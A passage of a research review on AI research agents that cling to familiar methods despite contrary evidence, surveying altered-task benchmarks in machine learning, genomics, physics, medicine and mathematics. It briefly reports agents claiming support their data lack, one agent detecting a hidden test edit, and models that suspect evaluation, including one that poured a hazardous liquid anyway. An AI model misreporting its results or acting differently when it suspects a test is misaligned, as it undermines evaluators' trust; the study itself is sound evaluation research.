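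ML-Master's memory recorded that each attempt had a bug but not its cause, and the agent was repeatedly instructed to tune, so its persistence with a familiar tool may not have been stubbornness. AIDE had a related problem: in its usual form, 46% of its attempts ran into bugs that the same run had already met, because separate branches of the search didn't share their errors. A shared list of known bugs cut this to 7.8%. Before counting repeated failures as persistence, designers should check that the agent could see the earlier ones.

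### Tuning with and without memory

Memory can greatly narrow the range of experiments an agent considers when tuning hyperparameters. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tuned 16 settings of a small image classifier in three independent runs. Two of the runs ended with the same values for all 16 settings. If each setting had just three equally likely values, two runs would match by chance about once in 43 million.

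Those two runs reached 85.8% accuracy, slightly above the 85.5% that random search found in 30 trials. None of the agent's roughly 25 trials failed badly, whereas 60% of the random trials did. The third run kept the original optimizer and finished at 84.1%, slightly below its starting accuracy.

According to Li, the model's proposals cluster in a narrow "conventional" region. Letting the agent accept some worse results, a standard way to escape a local optimum, did not help in these tests. The narrowness helps as long as the conventional settings are right, and none of Li's tasks made them wrong.

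Different searches can agree on a setting because it is good, so matching settings don't prove that the agent ignored its results. When Li's agent tuned the training of a small language model, all three runs settled on the same value for one important ratio. Optuna, an ordinary optimizer that doesn't draw on published research, settled on that value too. Only a task whose best settings are unconventional could show whether the agent would have moved away from conventional ones.

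#### Functions without names

In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and two from DeepSeek, to find the lowest point of a mathematical function. To keep the models from relying on memories of specific functions, they didn't say which function it was. The models saw only the limits of the search area, their earlier guesses and the resulting scores. For comparison, the researchers ran CMA-ES, a conventional optimizer that draws guesses from a normal distribution and shifts and reshapes that distribution as results come in. Each method had 50 guesses per function.

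The table averages the results over the three models. "Area explored" is the share of the search area that the guesses covered.

| Functions | Language model wins | CMA-ES wins | Area explored by models | Area explored by CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random formulas | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 from physical systems | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 standard test functions, two variables | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
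| 48 standard test functions, five variables | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

The random formulas have many low points, so going downhill from almost anywhere works well. In the physical systems, the lowest point is isolated, and the models often settled too early. In a separate test, Redko and colleagues gave each model ten random points and asked for more. The next guess was always closest to the best point so far, even when they told the models to act as Bayesian optimizers, which by design try regions where little is known.

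The function was unnamed, so these models had no literature on it to draw on, and in one sense they followed their results closely. They seem to have a general tendency to stay near the best result so far, which could look like a preference for a particular technique. The effect of this tendency on an altered task depends on the starter code. If the starting network has no batch normalization, adding it lowers the score, and a greedy agent goes back to the better network. If the layer is there from the start, the same agent might spend its whole budget on small adjustments and never try removing it.

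#### Feedback in a rare language

Redko and colleagues also varied how well the models knew the programming language. The models wrote kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics card. They used either CUDA, the usual language, or TVM IR, which is much rarer in public code, and received feedback on errors and speed after each attempt. Over up to five rounds, the share of kernels that compiled and gave correct answers generally rose for CUDA but fell for TVM IR.

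Feedback therefore seemed to help only where the models already knew a lot. TVM IR may also be harder to write, although the models got extra guidance on its syntax. Base 9 may similarly be harder than base 10.

The language models had trouble with unusual input sizes even in CUDA. Telling them the input size made no measurable difference, and they kept writing kernels with the same generic settings. This is perhaps the study's clearest case of models continuing to use a familiar method on a task it no longer suits. In TVM IR, a conventional optimizer beat the language models on roughly 70% of kernels with unusual sizes.

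There is good evidence that models can learn from results that weren't in their training data. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, 13 models ranked proposed changes to machine learning experiments by how well they would work. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without knowledge from past experiments and from 0.64 to 0.90 with it, so the weakest model with this knowledge did better than the strongest without it. Knowledge from other research settings also raised the average correlation in five settings from 0.63 to 0.73. However, the models only had to make predictions and did not have to act on them.

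### Giving up ideas quickly and projects slowly

In longer projects, an agent may have to abandon an entire approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this with two "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, then asked the researchers who had written each paper to review the result. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and additional computing for experiments. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

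One agent had to find a way to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tabular data, had changed in character. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small tests that relied mostly on artificial changes to the data. With over 100 hours left, it stopped looking for a better approach and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

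The other agent studied how to control a language model's personality. It had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. The first method gave some basic positive results, and the agent stopped after five hours without pursuing the other two.

The first agent did not persist with its six ideas. Small tests can easily miss a method that works, and an agent that never runs a stronger test won't discover the mistake.

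Both agents kept working on their projects for too long. They regularly asked another copy of the model for reviews, and in 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They rarely started again by giving the question to a new subagent that knew nothing about the failed attempts.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and saw many of the same problems. The agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly. The researchers couldn't try Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

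Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the negative conclusions. The researchers disagree about whether the underlying problem is a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an early idea.

An agent's log can be hard to interpret even when it has a clear label. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, labels one agent's decision "insufficient backtracking". The agent had to reproduce a result on images of handwritten digits, and after many attempts it still missed the required accuracy. It showed that the parts of its program gave the right numbers, treated that as sufficient and moved on, though it reported the failure in its paper. In the same run, it noticed that a table caption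 still made a claim that its own results contradicted.

An agent that abandons ideas as readily as the one in the TabPFN project would look good on an altered task, because it would drop batch normalization after one small, noisy run. The problem would show up on the standard version, where a single unlucky run could make the agent drop batch normalization too.

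## What altered tasks in other fields have shown

In most of the machine learning cases, a familiar method stopped helping by accident, but researchers in biology, physics, medicine and mathematics have deliberately altered tasks so that familiar knowledge no longer applies and measured how models responded. Many of these altered tasks are also harder than the originals, so a low score could result from the model's reliance on memory or from the added difficulty. Zhang and Li made the best attempt to separate these two causes, in a biology study that changed the data and kept the question the same.

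### Reversed evidence in gene data

Zhang and Li took multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark that draws on published studies of single cells. Each question comes with data on how active every gene is in every cell. One question asks which gene the researchers used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, and the other three options are well-known markers of other cells.

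For each question, Zhang and Li chose in advance a statistic that settles the answer. In the tendon example, it is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and the gene with the largest difference wins. They then made three edited versions of the file:

| Version | Edit | What the data now support | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Shuffle the cells and genes, and rename the donors | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
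| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | No answer | Change the answer, or report that the data can't decide |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 | PAX7 |

They recalculated the statistic on every edited file and accepted an edit only if the result came out as intended. The same check showed that the original data didn't support the benchmark's official answers to four of the 22 questions that a single statistic could settle, which left 18.

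Zhang and Li also had to hide the editing. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored in the header of a compressed file. Other files contained summaries calculated before the edit. Zhang and Li now run every version, including the original, through the same program to remove such traces.

#### Why one run can't settle it

Zhang and Li prove that no single run can establish that an agent relies on evidence. Suppose two agents take exactly the same steps on the original tendon file, analyse it flawlessly and answer PECAM1. On the reversed file, the first agent would switch to PAX7 and the second would stay with PECAM1. A grader who sees only the original run has identical material for both agents and must give them the same score, even after reading every line of code.

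The proof shows that a log can't establish with certainty whether an agent would follow reversed data, but the log can still be evidence if agents that write careful logs usually do. The argument also applies to a single run on an altered task, since an agent that drops batch normalization there might drop it on every task.

Zhang and Li's measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, therefore combines three runs. It is the probability that an agent

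- gives the correct answer on the original data,
- changes that answer or reports that the data can't decide when the evidence is gone, and
- gives the newly supported answer when the evidence points the other way.

An agent that guessed among four options would score 1/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, or about 5%. Zhang and Li use the preserved version separately, to check that editing a file doesn't itself change the answers. Answers on the preserved and original files agreed 98% of the time, the same rate as between two runs on the original files.

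#### What the agents did

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the three Claude agents got 95% of questions right with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was only 41%.

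Part of the gap comes from the multiple-choice format. The Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit when the evidence was withdrawn, often by ruling out the other three options. In the tendon example, Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was missing from the file and chose it as "the only option left". Choosing by elimination is reasonable when a question offers no way to decline. Zhang and Li then added an option stating that the data were insufficient. The Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs on withdrawn data and never on the original data, and their credit on withdrawn data fell to 31%. An altered machine learning task should also let the agent report that it found no improvement.

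The reversed files are closer to a task in which batch normalization does harm. The Claude agents followed the reversal in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. In one run, Sonnet 5 found that RHO, a gene known for its role in the eye's rod cells, was most active in cone cells. It decided that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods".

A biologist might do the same. If one file in 100 has mislabelled genes and the textbook is wrong about such a gene one time in 10,000, a labelling error is 100 times more likely than a discovery. The tendon question is also about what the original researchers used, which a swap in the file can't change. Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cells. Reasonable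 suspicion therefore seems to explain only part of why the agents kept the old answers.

Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Some of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer when data was withdrawn but didn't report that anything was missing. Every agent scores between 17% and 28% on a stricter measure that requires such a report. The table covers few agents and questions, so it is weak evidence that less capable models follow data better.

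#### Hiding the gene names

To test whether memory was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in ten of the tasks. They used the same codes in the data, question, options and background, so the agents could do the same analysis without knowing which genes they were looking at. These are the averages for the Claude agents:

| | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
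| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Once the names were gone, the agents did little better than guessing without the data but were almost as accurate as before with it, so they had already been able to do the analysis. The jump from 58% to 93% is therefore good evidence that their knowledge of the genes had interfered with their use of the data. Both GPT agents changed in the same way.

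Hiding the names also removes any reason for suspicion, because an agent can't tell that a coded gene has turned up in the wrong cells. The control shows that knowing the names made agents persist, but not that persisting was unreasonable. Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents followed reversals more often in runs where they had known the answer without data (62%) than in the others (57%), which doesn't fit a simple explanation based on memory. Renaming is the more direct test, though, since it compares the same questions with and without the names.

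Zhang and Li also used four synthetic problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, for which the agents had little to remember. In 53% of cases, the Claude agents' answers changed as the edited data required. Two runs on identical data agreed only 47% of the time, so inconsistent analysis could explain most of the failures.

#### What the graders rewarded

An agent that follows reversed data contradicts the benchmark's official answer. To measure how this affects scores, Zhang and Li compared runs that followed a reversal with runs that didn't, and calculated how often the runs that followed it scored higher, counting a tie as half. The result would be 50% if the grader favored neither kind of run.

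| Grader | Preferred the run that followed the data |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's official score | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 12% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol as judge | 10% |
| Opus 5.5, told to grade reliance on evidence | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, told to grade reliance on evidence | 73% |

The official score only compares answers with a fixed key, so it could hardly avoid favouring agents that ignored their own analysis. The AI judges had the key too, but they still favoured these agents even though they could also read the analysis. The judges improved greatly when their instructions added that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer, even if the answer matched the key.

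Agents said the data fully supported their conclusion in 84% of the runs where they followed a reversal, but in only 13% of the runs where they kept the old answer. Asking an agent whether its results support its conclusion could therefore expose some recitation with almost no extra work.

Zhang and Li built and checked every edit by hand, which limited them to 18 questions from one benchmark and four from the other. They ran most agents three times per version, and no human checked the AI judges. The uncertainty is large. For Opus 5.5, the 95% interval for following reversals runs from 39% to 80%. They also point out that responding to evidence is necessary but not sufficient for good science.

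### Physics with invented laws

Physics benchmarks usually change the law that generates the data, as NewtonBench does. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models get about 30% of NewtonBench's complex tasks right, and that even slight measurement noise halves their performance.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* classifies the NewtonBench failures of a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The most common problem was that the agent made claims its own data didn't support. In about a quarter of failures, the agent recognised that its data conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. These cases resemble persisting with batch normalization, although the hypothesis wasn't necessarily the textbook law.

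#### Famous laws and new ones

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compare original and altered laws directly in *SciGame*, using pairs of tasks with the same inputs, instructions and limits. They tested each law on its partner's data to confirm that the data could distinguish the two, and every law failed. Half of the comparison uses famous laws from the history of science. The other half uses relationships from papers published between April and September 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen.

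The agents received the results of four experiments and had to find the exact formula. These are the average success rates of nine models:

| Source of the law | Original law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| History of science | 58.6% | 0% |
| Recent papers | 21.3% | 8.9% |

The bottom row suggests that the altered laws are harder in themselves, since success fell by more than half even where the models had no published formula to remember. Memory probably also contributed to the drop to zero on famous laws, though not necessarily because the models kept to the textbook versions. Many formulas fit four results, so a model could hardly find the exact one without recognising the law. The drop may mostly reflect how much recognition had contributed to the 58.6%.

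Zhao and colleagues also let the agents choose their own experiments. On altered laws from recent papers, this raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 9.7% to 16.7% but lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's from 8.3% to 1.4%. Terra's rate also fell on the original versions of those laws, from 20.8% to 6.9%, so it had trouble with experimenting, not just with unfamiliar laws.

#### Too few experiments

DiscoverPhysics contains 22 simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles and forces that change over time. The instructions warn agents that the laws of physics may differ from ours. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, solving 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts.

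The benchmark has no matching worlds with ordinary physics, so its scores can't measure the effect of memory. Wiemann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to too little experimentation. One agent took measurements at too few moments and so missed a force that varied over time.

GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, but its predictions kept getting more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a law early and then tuning the law's parameters. The agent that spent ten weeks on an image classifier similarly kept adjusting one kind of attention.

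#### Does remembering the old law get in the way?

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* adds new terms to 118 published laws. Its researchers first tested whether models remembered the published formulas by asking them to write down each one from a list of its variables. All 14 models could recall the same 11 formulas, and no model could recall any of another 46.

The models then ran simulated experiments to find the altered laws. They recovered at least the published part in 92% of attempts for formulas that every model remembered and in 61% for formulas that no model remembered. But they recovered the complete altered law only 12% to 13% of the time, whether or not they remembered the original.

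If memory had stopped models from noticing the new terms, they should have done worst on the best-known laws. Their results didn't vary much with how well known a law was, which suggests that they failed because the new terms were hard to find. This isn't decisive, because memory could have helped models find the published part of a law and hindered their search for the rest, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, fits this possibility, since all 14 models found the published form and none found the complete altered law. GPT-6 did best overall, recovering 42% of the complete laws.

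#### When nobody mentions a problem

Agents given an altered machine learning task aren't told that anything is unusual. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* similarly has agents explore a simulated room with no hint about its physics and no research task. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. Giving Astra a task and a clue raised its rate to 28.6%. Raising its limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't help, because it stopped after about 40 either way.

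In one scene, a red ball unexpectedly began to move. Astra postponed its planned test, investigated and found the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash encountered a similar movement but continued with its plan. An agent could overlook a drop in accuracy in the same way, even if it had no particular bias toward batch normalization.

Some agents made the opposite mistake in the room with ordinary physics. An AI judge rejected 36% of reports on that room for inventing altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. Agents that expect an alteration can report one that doesn't exist, which is another reason to run the standard version.

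### The familiar diagnosis

Psychologists call the habit that Luchins found with his water jars the Einstellung effect. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for it in medical diagnosis with 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions. They selected cases in which two diseases were almost equally probable, then replaced the details that favoured the correct diagnosis with details that favoured its rival, leaving the rest of the description unchanged. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96% of them valid.

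The main measure, the bias trap rate, is how often the model wrongly gave the second patient the same diagnosis as the first, among pairs in which it diagnosed the first patient correctly. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | First patient correct | Repeated the old diagnosis | Second patient correct | Gave another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
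| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the best at diagnosing the first patient, but they repeated the old diagnosis for the second patient more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models have stronger priors, which make them overlook contrary details. The table supports this for Gemini but much less for GPT-5, which got the second patient right as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, though its mistakes were more likely to be the old diagnosis.

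Model size doesn't explain the differences either. The smallest of three Qwen3 models was the most prone to repeat itself, at 54%, while the two larger ones were both at 43%. Chen and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between size and robustness.

In over 35% of its errors, GPT-5 completely ignored the decisive symptom. In others it mentioned the symptom but analysed it too little or explained it away. A persistence score would not distinguish between these errors, although an agent that never looks at a result needs a different remedy from one that dismisses it.

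### When the old solution no longer works

In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues changed 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of school competition problems. For each, they wrote a simple variant that the original method still solves and a hard variant that it doesn't, changing as little of the wording as possible.

In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The chance that the three sit next to one another is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three are picked in order, and the task is to find the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit together, but now the second person picked must be in the middle. This is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 attempts. In about a third of its mistakes, it treated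 the problem as the original and answered 1/12.

OpenAI's o1-mini scored 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 91.0% and 78.1%. The simple variants control well for changes in wording and numbers but not for difficulty, because the hard variants were designed to require more advanced mathematics.

Huang and colleagues therefore inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors by hand and estimated that memory caused about 40% of its errors. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Showing models the original problem and its solution helped them solve some hard variants but misled them on others, and for most models the net gain was under five points.

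These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models are much better at mathematics. The extra difficulty should therefore affect them less, so any remaining gap between the simple and hard variants would be better evidence of memory. The more recent riddle results suggest that such gaps will vary widely between models.

### What carries over to machine learning

The main finding from the gene data, that a model's prior knowledge can outweigh evidence it is able to analyse, probably applies to machine learning tasks too. The percentages probably don't carry over, because a famous gene in the wrong cells looks like a labelling error, whereas a layer that lowers accuracy by a point is an ordinary experimental result. An agent might attribute that result to a bug in its code, but it has less reason to distrust the data.

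To adapt the name-hiding control, designers could write starter code with four compiled layers called A, B, C and D, which agents can switch on but not read. One of them, say B, would be batch normalization. A second group of agents would get the same compiled layers with their real names. If agents drop layer B after two bad results but keep "batch normalization" for five, the name is responsible. Both groups need compiled layers because an agent that can read the code can also check it for bugs.

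Evidence can also be withdrawn from a machine learning task, for example by leaving only 50 images in the validation set. The measured accuracy of a network that is right 90% of the time then has a standard error of about four percentage points. A few runs can't reveal a one-point effect, so an agent that reports a clear benefit from batch normalization is not basing that claim on its results.

Noise makes evidence-grounded accuracy harder to use. Suppose, as before, that the technique changes accuracy by one point and that identical runs vary by half a point. Comparing one run with the technique to one without it would then show the effect in the wrong direction about 8% of the time. An agent that relied on one such comparison in each version of the task would be right in both only 85% of the time. With three runs of each kind per version, it would be right in both about 99% of the time.

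The extra runs take a lot of compute. Zhang and Li analysed 2,944 agent runs, and the typical run on the original data took about 30 seconds. If each run had included ten five-minute training experiments, the total would have been about 2,450 GPU-hours, roughly the compute budget of the ten-week image classifier project. Designers of machine learning tasks will therefore have to use fewer tasks, and should choose ones with large effects.

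Gene files and patient descriptions give the model all the evidence, but a machine learning agent has to produce its own. The physics results suggest that many agents will stop too early. To distinguish this problem from persisting with a failing technique, designers can borrow from Zhao and colleagues and give some agents a finished table of results while others run the experiments. An agent that drops batch normalization when it sees the table, but not when it runs the experiments, is probably bad at gathering evidence rather than unwilling to accept it.

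Difficulty should be easier to control in machine learning than in physics or mathematics. The agent doesn't have to invent a new law or learn a more advanced method, because the starter code can list the alternatives. Scoring is also simpler, since an agent that drops a harmful layer gets higher accuracy on the altered task. An AI judge grading the written report might still favor the claim that batch normalization helps, so designers should first test the judge on two reports from the altered task, one whose conclusions match the results and one that repeats the literature.

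## What persistence does and does not show

Suppose an agent keeps using batch normalization after five bad results, on an altered task that has passed every check. It is tempting to conclude that the agent trusts the literature more than its own experiments. That may be true, but the same behaviour could have at least five other causes. Each should leave its own traces in the log, and designers can test each one by changing a single feature of the task:

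| Explanation | What the log should show | Change that should reduce persistence |
|---|---|---|
| The prior is too strong for the evidence | The agent reports the losses correctly, but its stated confidence hardly falls | Rename the technique, or make the losses larger |
| The agent doesn't read its results | Later steps never mention the losses | Print the comparison at the top of the agent's next prompt |
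| The agent doubts its own code | Debugging, rewrites and small checks | Supply an implementation that the designers have verified |
| The workflow rewards small changes | Minor variations on whatever the best network so far contains | Run the same model under a different workflow |
| The agent expects the final test to differ | It admits the losses but predicts that the technique will pay off on new data | State truthfully that the final test uses the same kind of data |
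| The agent suspects that the task is rigged | Remarks about the test, the grader or the expected answer | Add a truthful note that results may depart from the literature |

### Telling the explanations apart

An agent with a strong prior is easy to confuse with one that never reads its results, because both keep using the layer. Varying how much the layer lowers accuracy helps to tell them apart. An agent that weighs its results against a strong prior should remove the layer sooner if accuracy falls by five points than if it falls by one. If the agent never reads its results, the size of the fall shouldn't matter, but putting the accuracies with and without the layer in its next prompt should affect whether it keeps the layer.

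A mention of the loss in the log doesn't show that the loss affected the agent's next step. When Zhang and Li deleted the gene that settled a question, the Claude agents reported in 35% of runs that the question couldn't be answered from the data, and in 84% of those runs they gave the benchmark's answer anyway. The multiple-choice format explains some of this, but agents do something similar in open-ended work. *Into the Unknown* describes an agent that acknowledged its method had missed an efficiency target and performed worse on all three new materials, then wrote its paper around those outcomes.

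Agents can also raise the right objection and dismiss it. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent declared a hypothesis refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on its synthetic data. It considered whether the data might be unrealistically hard and called this plausible, but rejected it with three arguments that didn't address the problem. The agent had reached 100% accuracy on an earlier version of the data. It was defending its own conclusion, so a dismissal like this in a log doesn't have to come from a belief learned in training.

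Renaming the technique tests for such a belief more directly, as hiding the gene names did, but unfamiliar names can themselves make a task harder. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), swapping the meanings of familiar keywords lowered models' median accuracy on human-written programs by 19 points, and replacing the keywords with unfamiliar symbols lowered it by 32. If memory of the usual meanings were the only problem, the unfamiliar symbols should have been easier than the swapped keywords. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tested whether models struggled only because they read each symbol in several pieces. Using symbols that models read as one piece didn't help, and the paper concludes that the models have difficulty applying unfamiliar rules.

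An agent might drop a layer renamed "layer B" because it doesn't know how to use it. To check, designers should rename the layer in the standard version too. Suppose the new name reduces the share of runs that keep the layer from 60% to 20% on the altered version. If the share on the standard version stays near 90%, the familiar name was probably causing the persistence. If that share falls to 50%, the new name makes the agent less likely to keep the layer regardless of its results.

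#### Doubts about the code

Some agents persist because they are instructed to. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using agents in mathematics and machine learning, includes the rule "An experiment crash is a bug, not a bad idea" because agents often give up too early. One agent ran out of memory and concluded that its method "doesn't scale". The cause was an unnecessarily large matrix, and once the agent replaced it, the method clearly beat the baseline. The rule covers crashes, but an agent could easily extend it to low scores.

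Verifying the implementation removes most of the reason for doubt. If verification cuts the rate of bugs from one in ten to one in 200, then after two results of −1 the chance that batch normalization is really harmful is 91%, up from the 34% calculated earlier.

#### The workflow

Safdar and Saadeldin ran an agent for ten weeks and attribute most of its preference for small changes to the workflow, which had a strict keep-or-undo rule. When they let the agent search the literature and edit code, without changing the model, the share of experiments that changed the code rose from a few per cent to about three-quarters. They attribute other habits to the model itself, including its caution after a bold experiment failed and its repeated use of a few well-known papers. Because they had only one run, they offer this division as a hypothesis and propose testing it by running several workflows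 on the same problem.

*FML-bench* shows how to do that. It ran six agent designs with the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. Each design had 100 experiments per task and three attempts at every task. A simple greedy agent did almost as well as the best of the six, an elaborate tree search. The greedy agent did well on tasks where small changes often helped but got stuck where they rarely did. A seventh agent, which started greedily and searched more widely once progress stalled, beat all six. The scores measure improvement rather than persistence, but designers could measure persistence in the same set-up.

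Other evidence suggests that the workflow doesn't explain everything. In Ríos-García and colleagues' statistical model of task success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the software around it for only 1.5%. But they compared only two general-purpose software designs, and a strict rule to keep or undo each change could well matter more.

#### The final test and the suspicious agent

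FML-bench agents see only validation scores, and the final test uses data they have never seen. An agent might therefore submit a network with batch normalization despite its worse validation score, hoping it will do better on the new data. This would show up mainly in the final submission, since the agent would have no reason to keep repeating the experiment.

Suspicion is harder to interpret, because it can lead an agent either to keep the well-known technique or to drop it. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents that had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing their task, and 90 of them suspected a test. Of these, 73 reasoned about the purpose of the situation, for example by guessing what the testers wanted. An agent that thinks the testers want the textbook answer will keep batch normalization, while one that expects a trick may drop it without running any experiments.

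An agent's suspicion that it is being tested also does not always affect what it does. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, one model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but poured the liquid anyway. Among hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, such suspicions appeared in 19% of episodes with a single decision and 6% of longer ones. Some models rarely reveal their reasoning, so the absence of such remarks from a log is weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

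Researchers could tell agents, truthfully, that some tasks in the set give results that differ from the literature, and that only measured accuracy counts. They should include this note in both versions. But the note also gives agents a good reason to be less confident in the technique. If it lowers an agent's confidence from 95% to 80%, a single result of −1 then lowers it to 7%, compared with 26% without the note. A drop in persistence after the note is therefore weak evidence that the agent had been suspicious.

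#### Work already done

The agent may also be reluctant to abandon an approach on which it has spent a lot of effort, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compared search agents given ready-made histories of dead-end work with agents given matched histories of neutral documents. The results suggest that dead ends can make agents less likely to change strategy, beyond the effect of a long history alone. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in any of 12 conditions of a text-based test. Both findings could be right, because a description of someone's investment is quite different from a long record of one's own failed attempts.

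Designers can test whether an agent keeps using batch normalization because of its long history by giving a fresh copy of the agent a short table of the results so far. The original agent should get the same table, because a table also makes the results easier to read. If only the fresh copy drops batch normalization, the long history is probably why the original keeps using it.

Testing every explanation would take about 640 runs. Detecting a fall in the persistence rate from 60% to 30%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 40 runs per condition, and seven changes plus a baseline, each in both versions, make 16 conditions. It makes more sense to read the logs first and test only the two or three explanations they support.

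### A model whose prior is known

None of these tests shows how strong a commercial model's prior is or how training produced it. *Code over Words* (2026) uses Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing word blocks. For instance, breaking up the phrase "wall is stop" lets the player walk through walls. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, report that language models in that game kept acting on the familiar rules, but nobody had controlled the strength of the models' prior for those rules.

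Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore trained small language models from scratch on 9 million simple games. In each game, the player has to get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest, with one of two tools. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a share *ν* of games the chest has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed key looks the same either way. After *k* failures, the probability that the chest has changed is

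*ν* / (*ν* + (1 − *ν*) × 0.2^*k*).

The games came from a scripted player that switched tools with exactly this probability. On the last attempt, the hammer is the better choice when the probability is above 44%.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The key works in most games, so RL might be expected to make the models more stubborn. Instead, it made them more decisive:

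| Situation | Probability that the chest has changed | Chose the hammer before RL | Chose the hammer after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure, 5% of chests change | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| Two failures, 5% of chests change | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| One failure, 30% of chests change | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Before RL, the models hedged almost exactly according to the formula. After RL, they moved towards the better choice in each situation, whether that was the key or the hammer.

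This worked only if the models already switched often enough. In a second set of games, most players stuck with the key until it had failed four times. When players switched in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 RL runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When players switched in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs learned to, and RL made the hammer even rarer. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine obstacles tested, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some of them.

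The model attempts each problem several times, and RL reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from that group. Its chance of learning to switch therefore depends on how many groups contain at least one attempt that switches and succeeds. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning to switch.

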